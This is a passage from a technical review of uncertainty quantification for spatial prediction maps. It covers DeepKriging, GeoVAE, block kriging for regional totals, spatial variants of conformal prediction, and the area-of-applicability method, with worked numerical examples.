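DeepKriging, the method of Chen and colleagues, puts the spatial pattern in the network's inputs. It relies on a theorem that a random surface can be written as a sum of basis functions with random weights. The network receives the value of each basis function at a location, alongside inputs such as temperature. The functions are smooth bumps centred on increasingly fine grids. Four grids give 100 + 361 + 1,369 + 5,329 = 7,159 functions, so the network receives 7,159 values describing each location instead of only two coordinates.

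An ordinary kriging prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs DeepKriging uses, provided there are enough of them. A DeepKriging network could therefore reproduce that prediction without its nonlinear steps, which let the network fit skewed data and relationships that change across the map. DeepKriging is also faster than kriging on large datasets. With 12,800 locations, kriging took more than an hour and a half, and DeepKriging took three and a half minutes on an ordinary processor. On PM2.5 data for 5 June 2019, DeepKriging's mean squared error in tenfold cross-validation was 1.63, compared with 3.36 for kriging and 3.63 for a network that received only the coordinates and weather.

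DeepKriging has no kriging variance, because all the spatial structure is in the predicted mean, training treats the remaining errors as independent, and the trained network is a fixed function of location. Estimating uncertainty therefore requires an additional step. Chen and colleagues propose predicting a whole distribution, which they use to map the probability that PM2.5 exceeds 12 micrograms per cubic metre, but their main results concern accuracy, not coverage. *Exploring the Efficacy of Statistical and Deep Learning Methods* (2023), a comparison of methods for large spatial datasets, describes another approach, in which the network is trained on many resamples of the data and the results are used to build intervals.

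Zhan and Datta object that simple resampling ignores spatial correlation, and that it is unclear how such a network could provide spatially informed intervals. The objection is strongest in gaps between the data. Each of the finest basis functions is zero except near its own grid point, and Chen and colleagues remove any that are zero at every training location, so only the coarser functions remain in a wide gap. Networks trained on different resamples may then give similar predictions there because they have too few inputs to produce different ones, whereas the kriging variance would rise towards its maximum.

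Inside a well-sampled area, the intervals can still have good coverage. In *MCMC-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Generative Inference for Spatially Varying Coefficient Models*, Jeon, Scheffler and Guhaniyogi (2026) included DeepKriging in five sets of simulations, and its 95% intervals covered between 94.7% and 95.8% of test values. The test and training points lay in the same square, and Zhan and Datta's accuracy results suggest that this matters. Their version of DeepKriging predicted PM2.5 about as accurately as NN-GLS when the test cells were scattered at random, but it had larger errors when Zhan and Datta held out large blocks.

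### Coefficients that vary over the map

Jeon and colleagues' own method, GeoVAE, dates from September 2026 and deals with spatial heterogeneity more directly. It assumes that the value at location u is

y(u) = β₀(u) + x₁(u) β₁(u) + … + ε(u)

where the x's are inputs, the β's are coefficients that change smoothly over the map, and ε is independent noise. For example, β₁ could be the effect of urban land on vegetation, which might be strongly negative in a forested region and close to zero in a desert.

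GeoVAE represents each coefficient surface as a weighted sum of basis functions (144 in the simulations). For each surface, a network called an encoder takes all the observed values and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers (eight here). Another encoder combines these lists into a shared list of 16, because the surfaces may have patterns in common. A decoder then turns the surface's own list and the shared one into a distribution over its basis-function weights. Training rewards surfaces that reproduce the observed values and penalises encoder distributions that are far from a standard Gaussian.

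To make an interval, one draws the short lists and the weights at random, computes the coefficient surfaces and the predicted value, adds noise, and repeats this 500 times. Jeon and colleagues expect these raw intervals to be somewhat too narrow, a common weakness of variational inference, so they widen them using errors on held-out data. The guarantee of this conformal method requires the held-out and new errors to be exchangeable. They acknowledge that spatially dependent data do not meet this condition, but argue that it holds approximately if the model leaves little correlation in the residuals.

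In the five simulations, GeoVAE's 95% intervals covered between 94.1% and 96.6% of test values. Their average width was 1.9 to 3.5 units, compared with 4.1 to 5.0 for DeepKriging. The comparison favours GeoVAE because the simulated data came from a model with spatially varying coefficients. Even so, its intervals were much wider than the 0.98 units needed to cover the noise if the coefficients were known exactly.

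The test on real data used about a million satellite pixels from the western United States. The task was to predict a transformed measure of vegetation greenness, and the only input apart from location was whether a pixel was urban. The table compares GeoVAE with a similar network that ignores location and with two fast approximations to a Gaussian process. One, the local method, fits a small model around each new location. The other, the Vecchia method, conditions each value on a few others, much as NN-GLS does.

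| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Mean squared error | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoVAE | 94.9% | 0.167 | 0.0016 | 3 |
| Network without location | 95.5% | 0.325 | 0.0093 | 23 |
| Local Gaussian process | 95.1% | 0.089 | 0.0008 | 1,357 |
| Vecchia Gaussian process | 93.7% | 0.081 | 0.0005 | 23 |

The network without location also had good coverage, but its intervals were about twice as wide as GeoVAE's, so using location made the intervals much more informative. The covariance-based methods halved the width again. The Vecchia method's coverage was 1.3 points too low, but its predictions were much more accurate than GeoVAE's, and many users would wait 20 minutes longer for them. GeoVAE's advantage is speed, which would matter more for a global map. GeoVAE's 94.9% coverage was measured after the conformal correction, so it is weak evidence that the random draws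 alone describe the uncertainty well.

The correction applies only to the predicted greenness. Nobody can observe a coefficient, so the intervals for the effect of urban land rely entirely on the random draws. Jeon and colleagues found patches where this effect was about −0.2 to −0.3, and in parts of these patches the whole interval was below zero. They report how accurately GeoVAE recovered the coefficients in simulations, but give coverage only for the response, so it is unclear how far to trust these intervals.

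### Averages and totals over areas

Governments and landowners usually want the biomass of a country or a forest, not of a pixel. They can average the pixel values, but averaging the pixel variances does not give the variance of the mean. If all pixels have the same variance, the variance of the mean is the pixel variance divided by the effective sample size, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

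Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels, and the error in each has a standard deviation of 50 tonnes of biomass per hectare (t/ha). If the errors are independent, the error in the map's mean has a standard deviation of 50/100 = 0.5 t/ha. If their average correlation is 0.05, that standard deviation is 11.2 t/ha, the same as for 20 independent pixels. In that case, a nominal 90% interval that assumed independence would contain the true mean about 6% of the time.

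The correlation of 0.05 is an average over all pairs of pixels, most of which are far apart. If the pixels are 1 km wide and form a square 100 km across, the correlation function exp(−d/10), with d in kilometres, gives this average. The square covers a million hectares, so the standard deviation of total biomass is about 11 million tonnes, compared with half a million if the pixel errors were independent. In a square only 10 km across, the average correlation is about 0.6 and the mean has a standard deviation of 39 t/ha. The standard deviation of the mean is 3.5 times smaller in the large square than in the small one, whereas independent errors would make it 10 times smaller.

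Block kriging does this calculation properly. It predicts the average residual over an area, called a block, instead of the residual at a point. The variance formula keeps its form, with the covariances averaged over the block:

C(B, B) − c_Bᵀ Σ⁻¹ c_B

Here C(B, B) is the average covariance between all pairs of points in block B, and c_B lists the covariance between each labelled residual and the block's average. One estimates the variogram from held-out residuals, averages the fitted covariances over the block, and subtracts the variance that the labelled residuals explain. Labels inside the block reduce the uncertainty most. The result depends heavily on the fitted correlation at long distances, where variograms are often least reliable.

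NN-GLS can supply the variance of a regional average because it has a covariance function for the errors at any two locations. Each of GeoVAE's random draws is a complete map, so one could average each draw over the region and measure the spread of those averages. This spread would include uncertainty about the coefficients but not any remaining dependence in the noise, and the conformal correction for single pixels would not carry over to an average. Resampled DeepKriging networks have the same limitation. A canopy height map with a variance for each pixel but no correlations is not enough to calculate the variance of a regional average.

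Sialelli and colleagues therefore expect that the uncertainty of reported totals "will remain underestimated by default". Neighbouring pixels share training gaps, input errors and much of the same image patch, so their errors are almost certainly correlated. But estimating that correlation requires validation data dense enough to include many pairs at short and long distances, and the correlation probably differs between regions. Most mapping projects lack such data, and a user with only a layer of pixel variances can easily compute the total as if the errors were independent. Sialelli and colleagues cite work by Wadoux and Heuvelink showing that several prominent studies did not account for this correlation. They recommend that every project at least estimate the correlation in a few ecologically distinct regions.

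*From pixels to parcels* (2024) estimates the uncertainty of average biomass for land parcels in New York State, accounting for errors in the reference data, the sample and the inputs. According to Sialelli and colleagues, residual variance was the largest source of uncertainty for most parcels, mainly because nearby residuals were correlated. Few landowners could repeat the calculation, so the study also fits a simple regression that predicts a parcel's standard error from its size, forest cover and biomass density. Users can apply the regression to any part of the map without a covariance matrix, though presumably only where errors behave as they do in New York.

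The estimated change between two years can be more precise than the estimate for either year. If two annual maps each have a standard deviation of 11.2 t/ha for the regional mean, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the change has a standard deviation of 5.0 t/ha. With no correlation, it would be 15.8 t/ha. Sialelli and colleagues warn that this gain in precision can disappear when the satellite, the processing or the model changes between maps.

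When areas are estimated from a map of classes, bias is often a bigger problem than variance. Suppose cropland covers 20% of a country, and a map misses a tenth of it but labels 5% of the other land as cropland. Counting pixels gives 18% + 4% = 22%, which overestimates the cropland area by a tenth, however many pixels there are. Land-cover specialists therefore estimate areas from a probability sample of checked locations and use the map only to make the sample more efficient. They can then calculate the uncertainty from the sampling design, without a model of how the map's errors are correlated, but each country or district that needs a figure must have enough checked locations of its own.

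## Conformal prediction with spatial data

A kriging interval depends on a covariance function, and a Bayesian neural network's interval depends on a prior and a likelihood. If these are wrong, coverage can be far from the stated level. Conformal prediction needs weaker assumptions. It measures any trained network's errors on held-out labels and makes the intervals just wide enough to have covered a chosen share of those labels.

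### Split conformal prediction

In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, one divides the labels at random into a fitting set and a calibration set. One trains the network on the fitting set and computes the absolute residual of every label in the calibration set. The half-width of the interval is the k-th smallest of these m errors, where

k = (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up

and 1 − α is the stated probability. Suppose a team mapping canopy height wants 90% intervals and has 19 calibration labels. Then k = 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 7.4 m, a pixel with a predicted height of 22 m gets an interval of 14.6 to 29.4 m. With nine labels, k is 9 and the half-width is the largest error. With eight, 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval has to be unbounded.

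If the 19 calibration errors and the error at the new pixel are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, coverage is at least 90%. This is because the new error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The interval contains the new label exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20. With eight calibration labels there are only nine ranks, so even using the largest calibration error as the cutoff would give coverage of only 8/9, or about 89%. If no two errors are equal, coverage exceeds the stated level by at most 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of calibration labels (Sen and Saha, 2026, *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*).

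This argument holds for any network and any shape of error distribution. A bad network has large errors on held-out data, so its intervals are wide but still have the right coverage.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) cites the result that, for independent errors, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 19 labels, the guarantee holds, but coverage falls between about 77% and 98% nine times in ten, which is too wide a range for a dependable map. With 999 labels, the range is about 88% to 92%.

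Plain split conformal prediction also gives every pixel an interval of the same width, whether the pixel shows wheat or tall forest. One remedy is to divide each error by the standard deviation that the network predicts for that pixel. Another is conformalised quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019. The network predicts two quantiles, and the error is the distance from the label to the nearer quantile, counted as negative if the label lies between them. If the 18th smallest error is 1.5 m, both ends of every interval move outwards by 1.5 m, and if it is −0.5 m, they move inwards by 0.5 m. The same proof applies because it uses only the ranks of the errors.

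### Random, clustered and distant locations

Spatial dependence alone does not make data non-exchangeable. Mao, Martin and Reich (2020) prove in *Valid model-free spatial prediction* that observations are exchangeable whenever their locations are independent draws from one distribution, however strongly the values depend on each other. Even so, people often say that spatial data violate exchangeability because nearby values are alike. For example, *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction* (2026) gives dependence among stations, years and successive days as the reason for not claiming the coverage guarantee.

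The proof treats the true map as fixed. Heights read at 20 random locations are then independent draws from that map, so their order doesn't matter. Order is irrelevant for every possible map, so it is also irrelevant on average over all of them. When the map is also treated as random, the readings are dependent because they come from the same map, but the dependence is symmetrical: before the draw, every pair of the 20 locations has the same chance of being neighbours. The range of 77% to 98% for 19 calibration labels still applies to coverage over that one map.

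The result requires the new location to come from the same distribution as the calibration locations. People choose the sites for snow stations, so applying the result there calls for caution. GEDI's shots are not a random sample of pixels either. If a team holds out shots at random, most will be much closer to a training shot than the pixels between tracks are. The calibration errors may then be exchangeable with the errors at other GEDI shots but smaller than the errors over the rest of the map.

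Sen and Saha distinguish two ways in which clustered sampling or extrapolation can break exchangeability. The new error may come from a different distribution, as when a team calibrates a network in Europe and uses it in the Amazon. Or all the errors may have the same distribution, but the calibration errors may be more closely related to each other than to the new one. For example, if all the calibration labels come from a single valley where the network happens to do well, the calibration errors are all small and the intervals are too narrow elsewhere.

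Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage across locations, so high coverage on the plains can make up for low coverage in the mountains. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise warns that conformal prediction guarantees nothing for one fixed input. Mao and colleagues cite proofs that no conformal method can guarantee coverage at almost every location for every possible distribution. They found an exception when locations are drawn uniformly over a whole sphere and correlations depend only on distance. Coverage is then the same everywhere because all locations are statistically alike. Real maps have coasts and mountains, so the exception is of little practical use.

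### Weighting for an uneven sample

If the calibration sample is uneven in a known way, weights can restore the guarantee. Each calibration error gets a weight equal to the density of map locations at its site divided by the density of calibration locations there. Suppose mountains cover half the map but contain only 10 of 100 calibration sites, and the sites are random within each half. Each mountain error then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The half-width is the smallest error for which errors up to that size carry at least 90% of the total weight.

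The total must also include the weight of the new location, whose error is unknown. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the standard rule, which treats that error as infinite. The interval is therefore unbounded if the calibration errors account for less than 90% of the total weight. For a new mountain pixel, they account for 100/105 = 95%, so the interval is finite. With ten calibration sites, only one in the mountains, they would account for 10/15 = 67%, and the interval would be unbounded.

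Unequal weights also make the half-width less precise. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) uses the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², as a check, and in this example it is only 36 for the 100 sites. If the weights are estimates, coverage can fall. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) shows that it falls by at most the average absolute error in the weights, when these are scaled to average 1. Weighting cannot help in parts of the map where the sampling design had no chance of placing a site.

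### GeoConformal prediction

Lou, Luo and Meng (2024), in *GeoConformal Prediction*, give calibration errors less weight the farther they are from the new location. In their tests, the weights followed a Gaussian curve such as exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance and h is a bandwidth. The interval's half-width is again the error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. A location surrounded by large errors therefore gets a wide interval. The method needs only the errors and coordinates, so it works with any model.

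Distance weights make the prediction interval reflect local conditions, whereas a density ratio corrects for how the map was sampled. Lou and colleagues nonetheless present distance as a proxy for the density ratio, citing Tobler's first law. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) treats the two as separate factors and multiplies them. Lou and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee, but they assume a local, weighted form of exchangeability, which is most of what needs to be proved.

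The algorithm also leaves out the new location's own weight. Suppose that h is 10 km and all 100 calibration sites are 30 km away. Each site has a weight of exp(−4.5) = 0.011, for a total of 1.1. Under the standard rule, the new location has a weight of 1, so the calibration errors account for only 53% of the total weight and the interval is unbounded. GeoConformal prediction rescales the 100 weights to add up to 1, so it returns the same finite interval as plain conformal prediction. A finite interval is more convenient, but the user gets no warning that there are no calibration data nearby.

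Lou and colleagues first tested the method on simulated 100 by 100 grids. They took a perfect model, added errors with a known spatial pattern, and checked whether the method could recover that pattern. The method worked best when the errors formed large, smooth patches. Coverage also rose with the spatial dependence of the errors, and was above 86% even when the errors were scattered almost at random. Lou and colleagues do not state a nominal level for these simulations, but if it was 90%, as in their next test, coverage was somewhat too low for scattered errors. The spatial pattern of the data made hardly any difference.

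The regression test used house prices in and around Seattle and a model made of decision trees. Nominal 90% intervals from GeoConformal prediction covered 93.67% of the test prices. Intervals from a bootstrap, which retrained the model on up to 2,000 resamples, covered at most 81%. The bootstrap took almost nine minutes, and GeoConformal prediction took less than half a second. Giving the model coordinates as inputs narrowed the intervals by 37 to 48%, depending on the area.

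The bootstrap is a weak baseline, however, because Lou and colleagues took its noise from the model's residuals on training data, which are usually too small. A comparison with plain conformal prediction would be more informative, because with a random split the plain method would also have about 90% coverage. The main benefit of distance weighting should be more even coverage across neighbourhoods, which a single overall figure cannot show.

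For interpolation, Lou and colleagues predicted temperatures in Los Angeles County on 90 days, with 90 measurement points a day. On one day, plain conformal prediction gave every location an interval of width 1.15, while the widths from the weighted method ranged from 0.3 to 1.5. The researchers analyse the spatial pattern of these intervals but do not report their coverage. Each day had only nine calibration points. Under the standard rule, a 90% interval is finite only if all nine have as much weight as the new location, so any weighting by distance would have made every interval unbounded.

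Distance can also be a poor measure of similarity. A wheat field may be 50 m from a forest, but errors in the forest are of little use for estimating errors in the field. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatial Prediction for Nonstationary Spatial Processes* (Luo, 2026) therefore combines distance with the similarity of the inputs, and reports advantages over GeoConformal prediction in simulations.

### Standardising errors by kriging

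Mao and colleagues use spatial dependence to improve the prediction. They predict each observed value from the others by kriging and divide the error by the kriging standard deviation. An error of 3 m at an isolated site with a kriging standard deviation of 3 m then counts the same as an error of 1 m at a site with a standard deviation of 1 m. This scaling makes the intervals wider where observations are sparse.

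Their method is the original "full" form of conformal prediction, which has no separate calibration set. To decide whether 22 m belongs in the interval for a new location, the method adds 22 m to the data as if it were an observation, computes every standardised error, and keeps 22 m unless its error is among the largest 10%. It then repeats this for other heights. A neural network would have to be retrained for each candidate height, but for kriging a formula gives the interval directly.

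The global version weights all errors equally. Its guarantee requires random locations but not a correct covariance function. To show this, Mao and colleagues simulated data on a grid and raised or lowered each covariance parameter by 50%. Coverage of the global method's 90% intervals stayed at 89.7%, while coverage of the ordinary kriging intervals ranged from 82.8% to 95.1%. The conformal intervals were only about 1% wider with the wrong parameters than with the right ones.

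The local version gives more weight to nearby errors and, unlike GeoConformal prediction, includes the new location's own weight. It is justified because values close enough together are nearly exchangeable if the process consists of a continuous surface plus independent noise. Coverage approaches the stated level as observations fill the area more densely, but the guarantee is only approximate for a fixed set of observations.

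A dataset of 1.7 million canopy heights measured by airborne laser comes close to this ideal. At 10,000 test locations, the local method's 90% intervals covered 89.2% of heights, compared with 96.7% for ordinary kriging. The local intervals were also little more than half as wide. Although kriging's total coverage was too high, its misses were concentrated in the most varied parts of the forest, while the local method's were spread evenly. This result does not carry over to GEDI's sparse tracks, because test locations chosen at random from such dense data nearly always have an observation close by.

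### Whitening the calibration errors

To use kriging with a network or another flexible model, one can return to split conformal prediction, training the model on the fitting set and using its residuals there to predict those at the calibration sites and the new location. Sen and Saha point out that this wastes information, because a calibration site next to the new location helps to set the width of the interval but not to predict the value. The errors at neighbouring calibration sites also remain similar, so they carry less information than the same number of independent errors would.

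The proposed remedy, whitening, transforms the calibration residuals much as NN-GLS transforms training residuals. It takes the calibration sites in a fixed order and standardises each residual by kriging from the fitting residuals and all earlier calibration residuals. The new location comes last, so its prediction uses every label. Suppose two neighbouring residuals each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both are 2 m. The first gives a standardised error of 2. The second is predicted to be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 m, which leaves 0.2 m, and dividing by √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 gives a standardised error of 0.46. The pair therefore counts as one large error and one small one. The interval's half-width at the new location is the k-th smallest standardised error times the kriging standard deviation there.

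Sen and Saha illustrate the problem with 100 observations in two distant clusters and a new location in one of them. Errors are strongly correlated within a cluster and almost independent between clusters. They compared three ways of choosing the calibration set, each with 20,000 simulated datasets and known covariances:

- When all calibration sites were in the new location's cluster, plain conformal prediction and the global method had close to 90% coverage. The global intervals were no narrower, because the fitting data were all in the other cluster.
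- When each cluster contained half of the calibration sites, both methods again had close to 90% coverage, and the global intervals were much narrower than the plain ones.
- When all calibration sites were in the other cluster, both methods had coverage below 90%.

When the calibration sites were in the other cluster, the local method could not solve the problem. A small bandwidth made its intervals unbounded, a medium one raised coverage but widened the intervals, and a large one left coverage too low. Whitening gave narrow intervals that hardly depended on the choice of calibration set.

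In further simulations, Sen and Saha estimated the covariance from the data and used a random forest, not a neural network, as the mean model. Each setting had 500 datasets, each with 330 fitting sites, 166 calibration sites and five test sites. With random locations, coverage was between 89.5% and 92.2% for all methods in all nine settings. Whitened intervals were 14 to 48% narrower than plain ones, with an average of 35%. They were only about 4% narrower than the global method's intervals, so most of the gain over plain intervals comes from kriging.

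Whitening also made the interval widths steadier. When Sen and Saha kept the locations fixed and simulated new values, the relative variation in width was up to 2.5 times what it would be with independent data for plain conformal prediction, and at most 1.3 times for whitening. When they put the sites nearest the test locations into the calibration set, or sampled along lines or in clusters, whitened intervals were 14 to 29% narrower than the global method's, at similar coverage.

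These comparisons use split versions of Mao and colleagues' methods. The original version predicts each value from all the others, so it uses the calibration data for prediction too. One could train a network on the fitting set, keep it fixed, and apply the original global method to its residuals on the remaining data. This combination, which Sen and Saha did not test, might narrow the gap when locations are random.

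### Local weights or a covariance model

The table gives coverage of 90% intervals in three harder simulations. In the first, all calibration sites were in a small patch far from the test sites. In the second, the test sites were in a quarter of the map with no other data. In the third, errors were correlated over much longer distances in one half of the map than in the other half, which contained the test sites. The last column gives the coverage that Sen and Saha's diagnostic forecast for the whitened intervals.

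| Simulation | Plain | Global | Local | Whitened | Forecast for whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant calibration patch | 91.4% | 85.0% | 87.6% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Empty quarter | 85.3% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| Change in correlation distance | 86.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.8% | 86.1% |

With a fixed bandwidth, the local method gave unbounded intervals at a quarter of the test sites, and its 87.6% excludes those sites. When Sen and Saha instead chose the bandwidth by its performance on the calibration sites, every interval in this simulation was unbounded. If the calibration sites are close together, this procedure tends to select a small bandwidth, which leaves no calibration sites within range of a distant test site.

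Whitening had good coverage with the distant patch because its covariance model accounts for the similarity of the errors there. But it used a single covariance function for the whole map, so its coverage was low where the correlation distance changed. Only the local method reached 90% coverage in that case, because it relied mainly on calibration sites in the same half as the test sites. No method reached 90% in the empty quarter.

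The choice therefore depends on how many calibration labels are available near new locations and how much is known about the errors. Local weighting needs many labels near every new location, but it can adapt to unmodelled changes. Whitening can use a small or badly placed calibration set, and its coverage is exact for any arrangement of sites if the covariance function is correct and the errors have an elliptical distribution. Elliptical distributions include the Gaussian and some distributions with heavier tails, but they exclude skewed errors, which are common in pollution data. The global method needs neither condition when locations are random.

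Sen and Saha also prove a limit on how much coverage can be lost when whitening uses the wrong covariance, but the limit is very loose. With 166 calibration sites, if every standardised error has a variance of 1.1 instead of 1, coverage does not change because the ranks stay the same, yet their formula for Gaussian errors allows a loss of about 45 percentage points. The formula also requires the true covariance, which nobody knows in practice.

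### Fine-particle pollution and regions at risk

Sen and Saha used real data on the average 2022 concentrations of fine particles (PM2.5) at 723 monitors in the United States. A random forest with inputs such as elevation, land use and wind speed explained only 23% of the variation. Spatial dependence accounted for 67% of the variance of the residuals and extended over about 460 km, so the residuals had a lot of spatial structure that kriging could use.

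With the monitors divided at random into 20 folds, 90% intervals had the following coverage and average width:

| Method | Coverage | Width (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 88.7% | 5.16 |
| Local | 89.2% | 5.07 |
| Whitened | 89.8% | 4.85 |

The whitened intervals were 18% narrower than the plain ones. At the 20% of monitors closest to one used for fitting, the global and local methods gave even narrower intervals, but their coverage there was seven to eight percentage points too low.

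A harder test held out one state at a time. Coverage fell below 90% for all four methods, including 87.9% for whitening and 87.3% for the global and local methods, and whitened intervals were no longer narrower than local ones. The average shortfall was two or three points, but it differed greatly between states.

To find the states at risk, Sen and Saha use extra measurements from each region. They standardise the errors there as they would for a new location, compute the root mean square, and compare it with the threshold q, the k-th smallest standardised error from the calibration set. If the regional errors are Gaussian with a root mean square of 1.5 and q is 1.8, the intervals extend 1.8/1.5 = 1.2 standard deviations in each direction, and expected coverage is 77%.

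The diagnostic was tested on 19 regions with at least 16 monitors each, using half of each region's monitors to forecast coverage and the other half to measure it. In the third of regions with the smallest errors relative to q, the average forecast was 98.7% and actual coverage was 97.9%. In the middle third, the figures were 91.5% and 90.9%, and in the third with the largest errors, they were 76.9% and 74.4%. The diagnostic thus separated the groups of regions where average coverage reached the nominal 90% from the group where it fell well short.

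The averages are over 20 random divisions of the monitors, and a single forecast is less reliable. With eight independent monitors and a true coverage of 90%, chance alone would often move the forecast to 81% or 97%. The diagnostic also needs measurements in the region, and a user who has some might prefer to add them to the calibration set. Sen and Saha leave to future work how to widen the intervals in risky regions with a formal guarantee.

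### Intervals on explanations

*GeoXCP* (Lou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to explanations of a model's output. *The Cartographer as Auditor* (Luo and Lou, 2026) describes these explanations as SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the model's inputs. If a model predicts $620,000 for a house and its average prediction is $500,000, SHAP might attribute $80,000 of the difference to living area and $40,000 to location. GeoXCP adds an interval to each amount, such as $60,000 to $100,000 for living area, and the interval's width varies by location. Luo and Lou have built an online tool that shows these intervals for house prices in Seattle, incomes in New York and votes in American counties.

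Such intervals could stop an analyst from reading too much into a local pattern of explanations, but they are harder to check than intervals for prices. Once a house sells, anyone can compare its price with the prediction, but nobody can observe how much of that price is due to living area. Outside simulations, one can compare the intervals only with SHAP values computed from a model. Good coverage of those values would show that the explanation describes the model consistently, but not that a larger living area raises the price by the estimated amount.

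## Recognising places unlike the training data

Conformal prediction needs calibration labels whose errors resemble those at new locations, and many regions have no labels. But satellite images and climate maps cover nearly the whole world, so a mapmaker can still compare a region's inputs with those in the training data. If they differ greatly, the model is extrapolating, and its intervals are less trustworthy. *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, notes that inputs such as climate are also spatially dependent, so a model will probably receive unfamiliar values far from its training locations.

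### The area of applicability

In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) define a model's area of applicability as the part of a map where the inputs are similar enough to the training data for the cross-validation error to apply. Mapmakers already leave out some places informally. For example, a global map of nematodes omits Antarctica but includes central Africa, although neither had training data.

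The method first puts the inputs on a common scale. It divides each input j by its standard deviation sⱼ in the training data and multiplies it by a weight wⱼ for its importance in the model. To measure importance, Meyer and Pebesma shuffle one input's values at random and see how much the model's squared error rises. The distance between two places a and b is then

d(a, b) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ² (aⱼ − bⱼ)² / sⱼ² )

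For a new location k, the dissimilarity index is the distance to the nearest training point i, divided by the average distance d̄ between all pairs of training points:

DIₖ = minᵢ d(k, i) / d̄

Suppose a model predicts canopy height from greenness and elevation, with weights of 3 and 1. In the training data, the standard deviation is 0.1 for greenness and 200 m for elevation. A new pixel has a greenness of 0.8 and an elevation of 1,000 m, and the nearest training point has a greenness of 0.7 and an elevation of 800 m. Each input differs by one standard deviation, so the weighted differences are 3 and 1, and the distance is √(9 + 1) = 3.16. If the average distance between training points is 4, the index is 3.16 / 4 = 0.79.

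To decide whether 0.79 is too high, one computes the same index for every training point, using the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold. The threshold is the largest value left after removing outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.30, anything above 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 is an outlier. The threshold is then at most 0.60, so the new pixel, at 0.79, lies outside the area of applicability.

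Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulations. In each, they computed an artificial variable for the whole of Europe from six climate layers, sampled it at 25 to 100 random locations, and trained a random forest with 19 climate layers as inputs. The true error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability and was considerably larger outside it. In one example, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.08, and the true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The RMSE for the whole map was 0.10, which implies that only about 3% of the map lay outside the area.

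These conditions favour the index. The artificial variable was an exact function of layers that the model received, so a lack of similar training points was almost the only possible cause of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to be less informative where the inputs predict the variable poorly.

### A mask without probabilities

The area of applicability is a yes-or-no mask. A threshold of 0.60 puts a pixel with an index of 0.59 in the same class as one with 0.01 and in a different class from one with 0.61. The mask gives no interval or probability of a large error, and some predictions outside it may be good. Meyer and Pebesma therefore also use held-out errors to fit a curve that converts the index into an expected RMSE. This worked well in one example, but across the 972 simulations the estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true errors. An expected RMSE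 is also not a prediction interval, and any interval based on it would still need its coverage checked.

The mask also depends on the choice of cross-validation folds. In an example with 500 training points in 50 clusters, random folds gave an RMSE of 0.019 and a small area of applicability, inside which the true error was 0.022. Leaving out whole clusters gave an RMSE of 0.036 and a much larger area, with a true error of 0.046. Meyer and Pebesma argue that each area should be read with the error estimate from the same folds. This is reasonable, but it makes a mask hard to interpret unless the mapmaker also publishes the cross-validation design.

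Another criticism is that the index uses only the nearest training point. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) note that a place with one similar training point can have the same index as a place with eight. They instead count the training points within the threshold distance. In two simulations, they used each measure to estimate the RMSE inside the area of applicability and compared the estimates with the true values. R² was 0.74 for the count and 0.57 for the index with random samples, and 0.71 and 0.40 with clustered samples. On a real map of plant species richness in South America, parts of the western Amazon had a low index but few similar training points. Schumacher and colleagues still keep the mask because it shows users clearly where the model applies.

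Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliable predictions. It doesn't take much computation or need new labels, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it cannot replace prediction intervals, and Meyer and Pebesma recommend publishing both.

### Distance in a learned feature space

The method suits models with a few dozen meaningful inputs. An image network takes in thousands of pixel values, and the distance between two images' pixel values means little, since shifting an image of a forest by one pixel can put it far from the original. Distance-aware networks instead measure distance between features, h(x), the shorter list of values that a network computes from its input x before it makes a prediction. He and Jiang group these networks with kriging, as methods whose uncertainty depends on how dense the training samples are.

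One common design replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. The covariance between the predictions for two inputs is

σ² exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. As in kriging, the variance grows with distance from the data, but here the distance is between features, not locations. Far from all the training features, the variance levels off at σ². The training labels provide no evidence that σ² is right for a type of forest that nobody has measured, so the interval there is a default and not an estimate.

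A more basic problem is feature collapse, in which the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Training rewards only features that help to predict the training labels. Suppose images vary in greenness and texture, but greenness alone predicts height in the training regions. The network may then learn to ignore texture. If it does, an oil palm plantation as green as a beech forest would have the same features and the same small variance, however different its texture. The area of applicability can fail in the same way, because it gives zero weight to any input variable that had no importance in the training regions.

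Designers of distance-aware networks try to prevent collapse by requiring, for two positive constants a and b, that

a ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b ‖x − x′‖

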